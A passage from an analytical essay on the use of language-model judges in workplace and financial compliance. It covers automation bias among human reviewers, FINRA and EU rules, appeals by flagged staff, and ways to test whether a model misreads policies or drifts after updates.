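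A model can't lose its job, explain itself to a tribunal or pay compensation, so it isn't answerable in any ordinary sense, but the firm that uses it is. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), a supervisor who relies on a surveillance tool is responsible for any flaw in the tool's criteria that makes the system unreasonable. But the supervisor answers to the regulator, whose main concern is misconduct that the firm missed. This responsibility therefore does little to help a trader whom the tool wrongly accused, even if it may suggest that answerability doesn't require a human decision in each case.

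The last premise is the weakest, because it holds only if the reviewer meets the five conditions. Someone who confirms 160 alerts a day can be blamed for a wrong alert without having had a real chance to notice the error. The firm would then be holding that person responsible for a decision the model made.

### Inconsistent reviewers and long queues

People also apply rules inconsistently, as the Thai bar examiners did when they graded the same answers, and irrelevant facts influence their judgments. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked 505 people to evaluate comments that contained logical fallacies and were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. People were more likely to accept a fallacy when the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance. The same labels influenced three language models less. The participants were evaluating arguments, not applying policies, but a reviewer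 who reads a colleague's note on a case could make the same kind of mistake.

Whether a fallible reviewer improves the results depends on how accurate the flags are. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, 49 of the judge's 65 flags were wrong. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would reduce those 49 mistakes to about 6 or 7. If only 3 of the 65 flags had been wrong, the same reviewers would raise the number of mistakes to 6 or 7, mostly by clearing agents who did break the rule. A firm with a very accurate judge and a clear rule therefore has a reason to reserve human decisions for disputed cases. That reason is much weaker when the rule is unclear, because the judge's accuracy then depends on whose reading counts as correct.

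A high volume of alerts makes the conditions harder to meet. At three minutes each, reviewing the 5,500 daily alerts at the large institution described earlier would take 275 hours a day, the work of about 34 full-time reviewers. In three minutes, a reviewer can dismiss a joke but probably can't read a long conversation, check a policy and write down reasons.

The bank could instead divide the time unevenly. Suppose reviewers spend one minute on each alert that is obviously harmless and 20 minutes on each of the 275 that look serious. That takes about 179 hours, or 22 reviewers, and anyone facing an accusation gets a proper review. However, a reviewer may dismiss a real violation in one of the one-minute decisions. That may be acceptable if the aim is to protect people from wrong flags, but less so if the alerts concern market manipulation.

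### How reviewers respond to a model's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't point out. A compliance reviewer might therefore confirm a wrong flag or overlook a violation that the model cleared. Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect and make people ignore the machine altogether. Where most alerts are false, as on many trading desks, a reviewer may dismiss the real ones out of habit.

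The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. A firm has some control over all three.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is deferring to the AI. If a reviewer confirms 95 of 100 flags, those 95 may have been correct. A better measure, described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's advice. To measure this, reviewers have to judge some cases before they see the AI's verdict. Even then, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance can't be measured in cases where the first answer already matches the advice.

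Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, measured how people apply legal rules when an AI's advice is wrong. Their results cover 450 people in Germany, who each saw a simulated social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Participants had to report the illegal posts, choose the provision of German law each one broke, and give reasons. A third had no AI help, a third saw a single recommended provision with a short explanation, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Everyone with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

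| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, showing the arguments raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, even though the wrong provision still came with the stronger supporting arguments. The 5-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance.

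Taken at face value, the figures suggest that arguments work better than a single recommendation when the AI is right in less than about 86% of cases. If a is the share of cases the AI gets right, accuracy is 0.867a + 0.46(1 − a) with a single recommendation and 0.82a + 0.74(1 − a) with arguments, and the two are equal when a is about 0.86. Most of the alert queues described earlier are far below that level. The calculation assumes that people would trust the AI equally at any level of accuracy, which is doubtful, so 86% is only a rough guide.

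Wrong advice did the most damage when the suggested provision closely resembled the right one, such as incitement instead of hate speech. Important misreadings in compliance are often like this. For example, a judge that misreads an identity policy as requiring a second credential is much more convincing than one that cites a rule about refunds.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that requiring people to explain their decisions is enough. All participants had to write an explanation, yet 54% of those who saw a single wrong recommendation chose the wrong provision. Neither AI group wrote better explanations than the people who had no AI help. Requiring reasons may still help whoever checks the decision later, but it doesn't reliably make the person deciding think independently.

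Choosing the right provision did not lead to milder sanctions either. When the AI suggested an overly broad law, 92% of the people who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one recommendation. This difference could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public. Professional reviewers know their rules better, but they have long queues and work for the firm that bought the model, so it's hard to predict whether they would defer to the AI more or less than the participants did.

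Adding an explanation to the verdict can backfire. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that explanations can make people accept right and wrong recommendations alike, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that fluent explanations make language models' advice seem more credible. But explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to *Trusting the Tool*. So a justification that points to the moment when the agent asked for a date of birth should help, because a reviewer can check it in seconds. A paragraph arguing that the policy implies a second credential may persuade the reviewer without helping them check the verdict.

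Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary. A bank could show the reviewer the call and the policy, record a decision and only then reveal the model's verdict. This takes extra time, and *Is That Clear?* notes that people tend to like designs less when they have to deliberate. If the queue contains only flagged calls, reviewers already know the verdict, so the bank would have to mix in calls that the model cleared. This adds work but would also uncover some missed violations.

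None of these designs fully removes the difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with access to an AI that was usually right, and concludes that giving them useful help is far from simple.

### What US financial regulation requires

FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, the main rule on how American brokerage firms oversee their staff, already requires a registered principal (a supervisor with a formal qualification) to review messages and leave a written record. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant regulatory issues. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Supervisors can delegate parts of the work but remain responsible for it, and the people they supervise generally can't set the supervisors' pay.

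The rule therefore covers a reviewer's competence and part of their independence. It sets no minimum time per message and doesn't require reasons for each decision. Its pay protection guards against pressure from the traders under review, but not from a manager who wants fewer overturned alerts.

The rule also doesn't require a person to read every message. Firms can concentrate on the riskiest ones, and FINRA accepted in 2014 that a message that triggered no alert can count as reviewed if the surveillance system records that the message was checked. The required review may therefore be entirely automatic for most messages at a large firm.

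Advertising rules are stricter for now. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a principal to approve most retail communications before use. Retail communications are written messages that reach more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, such as advertisements and many social media posts. In July, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed replacing this requirement with procedures that each firm writes. The firm would decide which categories need a principal's approval, using factors such as the product's complexity, the author's qualifications and whether the message recommends an investment. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026) counts this among the most significant changes to the review of such communications in over a decade.

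FINRA gives several reasons for the change. The current rule exempts interactive posts but not static ones, and social media have blurred the line between them. AI can produce too many messages too quickly for principals to approve each one. Commenters also told FINRA that mandatory approval was "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to review or approve communications. The content standards would stay the same, and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them. A firm that stopped approving everything in advance would have to train its staff and monitor whether they followed its procedures.

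FINRA's figures show how much a principal's approval can miss. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms had to file before using them and 172,898 that firms filed afterwards. They found problems, some only technical, in 24% of the first group and 10% of the second. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so a qualified person had let these problems through. The figures don't include the problems that principals had already stopped, and without that number one can't predict the effect of dropping the requirement.

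Several of the public comments support the change but differ on what should replace the approvals. Mannello, an advertising supervisor at the brokerage group Osaic, writes in *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the current rule often requires the same review for very different risks. Gupta (2026) argues in *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14* that reviewing single messages is "theater" when a model can draft ten thousand. Gupta thinks firms should instead supervise the model and send messages to a person when their risk exceeds a threshold the firm has tested.

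A commenter who had run compliance technology at a brokerage firm asked FINRA for rules on the "AI reviewer", meaning a model that checks or approves messages rather than writes them. The commenter wanted named people to be accountable for the tool, and a qualified person to review ambiguous or slang-heavy messages by default. A model might misread "I got murdered on that position", which is a trader's complaint about a loss. Another commenter asked whether a firm could review a sample of an employee's podcasts and videos or would have to check them all. In its *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), the International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) asks firms to record who validated machine-made content and to assess that person's qualifications. The ICFDT issues professional credentials and acknowledges that it would benefit from rules that give them weight.

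Gupta's proposal makes sense for advertisements, where a wrong verdict usually delays a post or lets a misleading one through. It works less well for accusations against staff, because a bank can supervise its model carefully and still wrongly flag a trader, who then needs someone able to settle that individual case.

Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September, and FINRA doesn't appear to have taken a further step. In the autumn, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a separate change to Rule 2210 on projected investment returns, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*. In July, FINRA also proposed to stop requiring a principal's approval for late allocations of certain bulk orders, saying the approval was of limited use in automated trading.

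FINRA is more cautious about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. Its 2027 oversight report warns about agents that act with "minimal or no human validation", according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA's earlier guidance asked firms to consider where to put a "human in the loop" but left the choice to them.

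### What EU law requires

Four EU laws give people some protection from automated verdicts, but none covers everyone whom a compliance judge might flag.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People subject to high-risk AI, including systems that monitor workers | Overseers must be able to understand the system and override its output |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a significant decision based solely on automated processing | Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally obtain human intervention and contest it |
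| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of online platforms, except the smallest | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms, such as delivery riders | A human must decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account |

The AI Act classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, with some exceptions, so many AI systems that judge calls and traders' messages should be covered. Ordinary content moderation is not on the high-risk list. Article 14 requires designers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and another article requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But these provisions don't require a human decision in each case, so an overseer who could override verdicts but never does might satisfy them.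 The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from European data-protection authorities, a firm can't avoid the article by having someone click "confirm" on every verdict. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a verdict that managers almost always follow might count as the decision. The effect on the person must also be significant, which a lost bonus might be and a coaching note probably isn't.

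Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can remove a post automatically but can't decide the user's complaint solely by automated means. That wording leaves room for staff to supervise the complaint system without reading each complaint.

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring real authority. It reserves the most serious decisions for humans and protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for overriding the system, which is the condition firms can most easily undermine unnoticed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers a rider whose account a delivery app suspends, but not an ordinary call-centre employee with the same kind of score.

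### Appeal by the person judged

A reviewer with full authority can still get a case wrong because the record is incomplete. If a caller confirmed their identity on a keypad and the transcript doesn't show it, the agent may be the only person who knows. An appeal lets the agent tell the reviewer. Agents can also appeal the model's confident verdicts that the firm never sent to a reviewer.

To appeal a verdict, people need to know that it exists and how it will affect them. They also need to see the rule as the judge applied it. An agent who hears only "failed identity verification" can't say much in reply, but one who sees that the guidance required two credentials can point out that the policy accepts a date of birth. People also need the evidence behind the verdict, such as the relevant passage of the call, and someone other than the original reviewer who can overturn it.

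EU platforms must already provide much of this. When they remove a post, the Digital Services Act generally requires them to state the facts and rule they relied on and whether they used automation, and users have at least six months to complain. The Platform Work Directive entitles workers to written reasons for the most serious decisions and lets them request a review. The platform must answer that request within two weeks.

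American traders get less information. FINRA allows firms to disclose how they monitor messages and trades to supervisors only, and Rule 3110 contains no procedure for an employee to contest an alert. Some secrecy is justified, because a trader who knows the criteria can avoid detection, and one who learns of an alert too early can destroy evidence. But a firm could keep its detection methods secret and still show an accused trader the rule and the relevant messages before penalizing them.

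Appeals don't help people who never learn of the verdict, such as an agent whose average score drops slightly after a wrong flag. Nor do they help people who can't spare the time, don't write the language well or fear annoying a manager. When the judge wrongly clears someone, the customer or investor harmed usually has no decision to appeal, although EU users can complain when a platform leaves up content they reported.

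The number of errors that appeals correct depends on what the bank does after one succeeds. The judge read the bank's identity policy too strictly and wrongly flagged 300 calls on which agents asked only for a date of birth. If agents appeal 5% of those flags and win every time, and the bank corrects only the appealed scores, it fixes 15 and leaves 285 wrong. If the bank instead treats the first successful appeal as evidence that the judge misread the policy, it can search for every flag with the same justification and correct all 300.

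## Who checks how the model reads the rules, and how

If one successful appeal leads the bank to correct all 300 flags, someone has checked how the judge reads the identity policy. Most reviewers check only the call in front of them. Suppose ten team leaders share the bank's flags, and each overturns 30 of the 300 wrong ones in a month. Each team leader sees one or two of them per working day, among many other flags, and may treat them as isolated mistakes. The judge keeps requiring a second credential and produces about 300 more wrong flags the next month. To find the misreading, someone has to compare many verdicts on the same rule with what the rule's owner meant.

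### Cases the rule's owner has already decided

The most direct method is to test the judge on a fixed set of borderline cases. For the identity policy, the compliance department could choose 40 calls, such as one where the agent asked only for a date of birth and one where the customer gave it unprompted. It records the correct verdict on each call, with a reason. Someone then runs the judge on the whole set before the bank starts using the judge, and again after every change to the model, the prompt or the rule. The cases have to be borderline because a judge that misreads the policy will still get most easy calls right.

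Pinterest does something similar with a language model that estimates how often users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how policy specialists label a test set for each policy. Pinterest starts using the model's figures only if they are close enough to those from a majority vote of three human reviewers. The team repeats the tests with refreshed cases and considers them essential at every model update, because recall (the share of violating content a model catches) differed by ten points or more between models.

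A fixed set of test cases can't show whether the model misreads situations that aren't in it, such as calls about a new product. The compliance department should also hide some of the cases from whoever writes the prompt, so that nobody can fit the prompt to them.

A new version of a judge can also decide cases differently while getting the same number right. Suppose the old and new versions each get 180 of 200 cases right, but the new one corrects 12 of the old mistakes and makes 12 others. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing AI systems, recommends measuring the share of cases whose outcome changes between versions, here 24 of 200, or 12%. A change isn't necessarily bad, but someone should read those 24 cases. The paper also recommends testing each update on both old and new cases.

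### Model updates

A firm that switches to every new release has to repeat these tests often. Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers. The study recommends recording the exact version used and rechecking any pass mark against human decisions for each version.

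Newer models are not always stricter, though many people expect them to be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) updated three open models that scored research proposals, without changing the prompt. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 test proposals, half of which the researchers had selected as clearly sound or clearly flawed. On 220 ordinary proposals, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A firm should therefore rerun some ordinary calls as well as its borderline set, because the borderline set alone may exaggerate a change.

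The third update made the judge nearly useless. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but its comments were still specific to each proposal, so a manager who read only the comments would not have noticed. The model did not have this problem when it reviewed computer code.

Zhang and Yang found that about 200 test calls to the model were enough to tell which kind of change had occurred. If all scores have moved up or down together, a firm can adjust its pass mark. If the order of the cases has changed, the firm has to score them again. If the new version gives nearly every case the same score, the firm shouldn't use it. A judge that answers only "violation" or "no violation" has no pass mark to adjust, so the firm would have to look at which verdicts changed.

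*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar variety in essay grading. All five updates it examined changed how strictly the model graded, but some made it stricter and others more lenient, even within one family of models. Agreement with human graders rose after one of two successive Claude Sonnet updates and fell after the other. Neither study tested compliance checking, so the sizes of the changes probably don't carry over, but both studies give good reason to test every update.

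A model provider can also change a model without telling its customers. If the share of flagged calls then rises from 8% to 11%, the bank can't tell whether agents have become careless or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing old cases with fixed human labels into the judge's daily work. These cases stay the same, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

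Scores vary a little by chance, so a bank that checks for a change every day will eventually see one that isn't real. Li simulated the common practice of testing recent scores at the 5% significance level each time a new one arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If nothing has changed, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the bank checks. The bank can raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. Li ran several bets at once, which requires a higher threshold. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li made the prompt stricter instead, it correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs. Both changes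 were probably larger than most unannounced updates, and the judges were scoring AI-written answers, so a subtle change in how a compliance judge reads one rule could take much longer to detect.

### Blind re-review

The bank also needs to know how the judge handles ordinary calls. In a blind re-review, people decide a random mix of flagged and cleared cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should separately decide some of the same cases, so the bank can see how often reviewers disagree. This method can find wrong flags and missed violations in situations that nobody thought to include in a fixed set, but it won't find a misreading by the judge that the reviewers share.

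Reading a random sample of cleared messages is also a weak way to find rare violations. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and find no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the institution with 5.5 million messages a day, a 0.3% rate would mean roughly 16,500 missed violations a day. To show that there are fewer than 300 a day, reviewers would have to read about 55,000 cleared messages without finding a violation. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 570 working days.

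Pinterest needs fewer labels because it is more likely to sample items that another model scores as risky. To correct for this in the estimate, an item that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. Dobi and colleagues report that violations were 6 to 11 times as common in this sample as in one drawn by number of views alone.

A bank could do the same with cleared messages, as long as every message has some chance of selection. If the risk scores are poor, the estimate stays right on average but becomes less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, badly degraded scores made the margin of error 63% wider. The risk scores should come from something other than the judge, because the judge would probably give low scores to the violations it missed.

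### Correcting the measured rate of violations

Managers may assume that if a judge flags 8% of calls, agents broke the rule on 8% of them. But some flags are wrong and some violations go unflagged. With recall r, false-positive rate f and a true violation rate b, the share of calls flagged is:

m = rb + f(1 − b)

Solving for b gives:

b = (m − f) / (r − f)

If the judge flags 8% of calls, with 85% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the corrected violation rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 3.75%. Out of 1,000 calls, about 32 of the 80 flags are correct and 48 are wrong. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to interpret screening tests since 1978. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting it when the false-positive rate is at least a tenth of the measured rate, and in this example the false-positive rate is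 more than half of the measured rate.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the estimate of f. If the bank estimated f at 5% because 10 of 200 compliant calls were flagged, the true false-positive rate could be from 2.4% to 9%. The corrected violation rate could then be from zero to about 7%, even if the recall figure were exact. With 2,000 compliant calls, the range for the corrected violation rate would narrow to roughly 2.5% to 4.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to calculate margins of error that include this uncertainty.

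*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports the same difficulty with real records. The researchers used a model to find signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police incident logs, then corrected its counts using a sample that people had reviewed. The correction lowered the count for every type of vulnerability because the model had been too sensitive. The margins of error were wide, especially for the rarer types, partly because the reviewed sample was small.

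The correction fails if a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a working judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions, and in one set of conversations the judge reported no failures. No formula can recover the true rate from that, so people have to check some of the conversations. Even when a judge does flag some failures, low recall can hide most of them. If it catches only 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%.

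A model update can make an old correction misleading. Suppose an update raises the judge's false-positive rate from 5% to 6.5%, while agents behave as before. The judge now flags 9.4% of calls. If the bank still uses 5% in the formula, it will calculate a violation rate of 5.6% and conclude that violations have risen by almost half. The bank therefore needs a new blind re-review after each update. The corrected rate also doesn't identify the agents who received the 48 wrong flags, so it does nothing to help them.

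### Edits, logs and written rulings

Some checks need few or no human labels. A firm can regularly delete or swap the rule, as Sadhu and colleagues did, and count how many verdicts change. They point out that firms can run this test without relying on a vendor's accuracy claims, and recommend using data that resembles the firm's own. A firm can also change the agent's name or past scores, which should not change the verdicts. The firm should choose its test cases separately for each model, because only 6 of the 3,946 cases in the study were ones that all four general-purpose models got right with the rule and wrong without it.

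These tests show whether a verdict changed, but not whether the new verdict is correct. A more specific edit can show both. If the compliance department changes "one credential" to "two credentials" in the policy, it knows which calls should now fail. A judge that failed those calls before the edit was reading the policy too strictly, and one that still passes them afterwards isn't applying the new text.

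Once a firm has detected a misreading by other means, a log lets it find the other verdicts that the misreading affected. For each verdict, the firm should store the model version, the full prompt and the text of the rule. If the bank learns in October that a prompt change in June introduced the second credential, it can find every identity flag since June and judge those calls again. Pinterest keeps such records for each daily run, and sometimes relabels old content after a policy changes so that its figures remain comparable.

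The version name may not be enough to show that a model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, but code it wrote the next day failed one, and gives an unannounced change at the provider as the suspected cause. A single failure could also be random, so a log works best alongside a fixed set of cases that the firm reruns regularly.

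The compliance department should also write down its rulings on unclear cases. An entry might record that a date of birth is enough for a change of address, along with who decided this, when and why. The department can add the ruling to the judge's guidance and the call to its fixed set. Reviewers can consult the ruling so that they don't decide the same question differently.

*Case as Judge* (2026) goes further and replaces the model's reading of the policy with past decisions. The system compares a new post with stored cases, and each sufficiently similar case counts as a vote for its own label. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases. Verdicts are easy to trace, but similar words can describe different conduct. An agent who asks for a date of birth to verify a caller may sound much like one who asks for it to complete a form. Stored cases also can't help with questions that haven't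 come up before.

### Overturned verdicts and second models

The ten team leaders could have discovered the misreading if someone had combined their decisions. A firm should group overturned flags by rule and by the judge's stated reason. If reviewers overturn 10% of all flags but 90% of those that mention a missing second credential, a few dozen cases are enough to reveal the problem. At Pinterest, specialists examine recurring violations that have a large effect on the estimates. They sort these cases into unclear policies, new threats and model mistakes, because each needs a different response.

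This analysis mostly reveals strict readings, because reviewers rarely see the calls that a lenient judge has cleared. It also depends on reviewers being willing to overturn the judge. If they confirm everything, the low rate of overturned flags will make a bad judge look accurate.

Firms can also have a second language model check the judge, which is cheap enough to do for every verdict. How much this helps depends on how many errors the two models share. Suppose each is wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 10 cases, and the checker will flag the judge's other 90 or so mistakes. If a shared misreading makes both models wrong on the same 80 cases, the checker will flag only the other 20.

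Some overlap is likely, as with the bar exam answers that most models graded leniently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Gemma 4, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 mostly gave posts the same labels and cited only a few of the policy's rules. The models may therefore agree partly because they overlook the same parts of the policy.

Using several models can still help with errors they don't share. Dobi and colleagues report that a majority vote of three models missed fewer violations and raised fewer false flags than a typical single model. Policy owners can also use disagreements between models to find boundaries that need clarifying. In the moderation study, for example, Gemini 3.5 labelled many posts as merely rude that Gemma 4 had labelled as intolerant or threatening.

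### What regulators expect

FINRA's 2026 oversight report says American brokerage firms "may want to consider" testing generative AI, including for accuracy and reliability, and monitoring it once it is in use. Monitoring may include storing prompts and outputs, "tracking which model version was used and when", and having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias. These steps are not new requirements, but firms must already have a reasonably designed supervisory system, and one that relies on an untested model might not qualify.

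FINRA's suggestions don't include comparing the model's reading of a rule with that of the rule's owner. A firm could keep perfect logs and review outputs every week without noticing that the model and the reviewers misread a rule in the same way.

The British FCA also relies on existing rules. In July 2026 it published *The Mills Review*, on the future of AI in retail finance. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that there will be no separate AI rulebook. The review says that capable models "still require controls for reliability, consistency, explainability and accountability" (quoted by the law firm Freshfields, 2026). Freshfields expects the FCA to look increasingly at whether firms can show that a system still works in practice, not just that it did well before launch.

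In October, the FCA followed this with examples of good and poor practice, in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes them as help with applying the existing framework. The FCA had already cited as good practice a tool that searches call recordings for signs of vulnerable customers, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. This use of AI is close to a compliance judge's work.

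The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, expects large British banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it. Its statement on model risk covers models of all kinds, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists it among the material relevant to AI. Validation could include testing how an AI judge reads the rules.

Several EU acts impose similar duties. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers that use high-risk systems to monitor them, keep their automatic logs for at least six months and inform workers' representatives before introducing them. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation, and the largest ones must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results. The Platform Work Directive requires delivery apps and similar platforms to evaluate the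 effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. None of these laws specifically requires a firm to test an AI judge on borderline cases that the rule's owner has decided.

### Published checks of working judges

Nobody seems to have published an independent audit that compares a working compliance judge's verdicts with the rule owner's decisions. The most detailed account of routine checks comes from Pinterest, but its own employees wrote it, and the company keeps the actual violation rates confidential. Pinterest also uses the model's verdicts only to measure how common violations are, not to act against users, so a wrong verdict doesn't directly affect anyone.

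Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who tested models for fairness on real call-centre transcripts, also worked for a vendor, and they didn't test whether the models read each firm's scorecard as the firm intended. The annual audits under the Digital Services Act are independent, but they cover a platform's compliance with the whole act. The Oversight Board may eventually publish something closer to an independent check of how a model reads the rules, since Meta has given the board confidential access to its new moderation system.

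### Who should do the checking

Six groups could check the judge's reading of the rules.

| Who checks | Knowledge | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance department | Knows what house rules mean | Full records, but often not the vendor's model | Often wrote the guidance and chose the judge |
| Vendor | Knows the software and its updates | The system, and customers' data if contracts allow | Sells the product |
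| Internal auditor | Knows how to test controls, less about each rule | Can usually demand any record in the firm | Works for the firm, but not for the department under review |
| Regulator | Knows the law, but not house rules | Can demand records | Cares most about missed misconduct |
| Outside auditor | Depends on whom the firm hires | Whatever the firm or the law allows | The firm usually pays |
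| Representatives of the people judged | Know how the work is done and which flags seem wrong | Usually very little | Want fewer flags |

Only the compliance department can say what a house rule means, so every check depends on the department's answers. But the department may be reluctant to look for misreadings in guidance it wrote, especially if finding one means reopening thousands of old verdicts.

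A vendor may notice that several customers have the same problem and can warn them before an update. But it shouldn't be the only one checking, because it loses business if its product performs badly. The FCA has warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

A regulator can settle what the law means, but it can't test every firm's AI judge after every update. The FCA offers AI Live Testing, in which it and a technical partner, Advai, work with firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. This may help the firms that take part, but only some do.

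Outsiders without special access can still detect some problems, but they can rarely find the cause. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether models follow their own stated policies when people use slurs that their communities have reclaimed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked what OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models refused to discuss and found undocumented changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had changed their policies, updated something else or done nothing. An auditor with access to the logs could have ruled out some of these explanations.

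Agents and their representatives are well placed to notice when the judge reads a rule too strictly, because they receive the mistaken flags. They have little reason to report violations the judge missed, so customers or investors also need a way to submit cases.

No single group has all the knowledge, access and independence needed, so firms should divide the work. At the bank, the compliance department could decide the borderline calls. Internal auditors could choose the random samples, keep some test cases secret and report the results to the board. Agents' representatives could add calls they think the judge misread, and the vendor's contract could require it to announce every update in advance. If flags can lead to people losing their jobs, the bank should also let an outside auditor repeat some of the tests.

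A small call centre can't afford all of this. But its manager can judge 40 borderline calls in a few days, let the agents choose half of them, and test the software on the same calls again whenever it changes.
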